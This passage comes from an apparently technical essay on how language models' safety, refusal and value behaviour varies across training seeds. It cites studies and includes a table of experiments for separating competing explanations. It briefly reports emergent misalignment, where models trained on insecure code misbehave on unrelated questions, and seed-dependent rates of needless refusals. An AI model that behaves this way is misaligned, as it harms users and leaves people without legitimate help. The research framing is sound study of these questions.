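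Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models' output probabilities diverge during pretraining and then converge again. Larger models converge faster, and the smallest never do. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes fifty pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million parameters. Most runs developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. Both studies mainly measure typical behaviour, so they could miss a conflict between objectives that affects only a few prompts.

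A model's safety and political preferences can vary between training runs even when the training data is the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five fine-tuned copies of each model that differed only in their seed, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) kept the training examples fixed and measured political preferences over three seeds. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the training method.

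*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests, using two random seeds. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 0.023 and the rate of needless refusals by up to 0.080. A near-tie between the objectives would produce this pattern even with a single optimum. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, an error of 0.1 in one score moves the probability of choosing one of two responses from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6% (own calculation). Small chance differences in training therefore matter most for borderline requests, where helpfulness and harmlessness nearly balance.

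The spread between seeds can be larger than the effect under study. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models three times with each of two rewards. With a reward for accuracy, its measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. With a reward for faithful reasoning, it was between +0.063 and +0.110, so a single run of each could have shown either reward scoring higher. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between seeds in a 35-billion-parameter model exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe that it tested. It estimated the standard deviation at 4.4 percentage points from only three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

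There is also good evidence on the other side. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 32-billion-parameter models to write code. Success rates varied by half a point or less between seeds, and the trade-off between correctness and speed was the same in every run. The reward may matter as much here as the size of the model, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, which leaves little room for interpretation.

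The same question arises in research on emergent misalignment, in which models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that stopping training early often avoids it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for alternative optima by changing the learning schedule, and found no strong examples of runs with a similar training loss and better behaviour. The training is again not a game, and its data and length explain these results better than many equally good optima would.

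### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true of the same model, but they predict different results if a developer changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Several equilibria | Freeze the pressures each run ended with, then retrain with new seeds | Behaviour follows the pressures, whatever the seed |
| Vague principles | Rewrite the disputed principle, then retrain | Judges agree more, and so do models |
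| Different data | Change the data and keep the seed, then the reverse | Changing the data has the larger effect |
| Many equally good optima | Train runs that behave differently for longer | Their training scores stay equal and their behaviour stays different |
| Unstable training | Take smaller steps, or average over recent versions of the model | The runs move closer together |

The test for several equilibria applies only if the objectives respond to each other during training, as in a primal-dual method. Suppose one run ends with a heavy weight on helpfulness and gives full answers, while another ends with a heavy weight on harmlessness and refuses. If the runs reached different equilibria, training again with the first run's weights fixed should produce full answers with any seed, and training with the second run's weights fixed should produce refusals. If the behaviour still varies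 with the seed when the weights are fixed, that variation does not come from the interaction between the objectives. A developer should also check that changing either objective's weight alone would not improve the result for that objective, since a run may have stopped before reaching an equilibrium.

The same test helps identify the cause when behaviour keeps changing within a run. A game without a pure equilibrium can cycle indefinitely, like the two generators on the congested network, but a badly chosen training step can also cause cycling. Freezing the pressures stops cycling caused by the game but may not stop cycling caused by the training step.

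All of this takes more runs than most studies have. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two methods takes 16 runs of each, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 99. Finding a second equilibrium can be harder still. If one run in ten ends there, a study with three seeds has a 73% chance of missing it, and a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it (own calculation).
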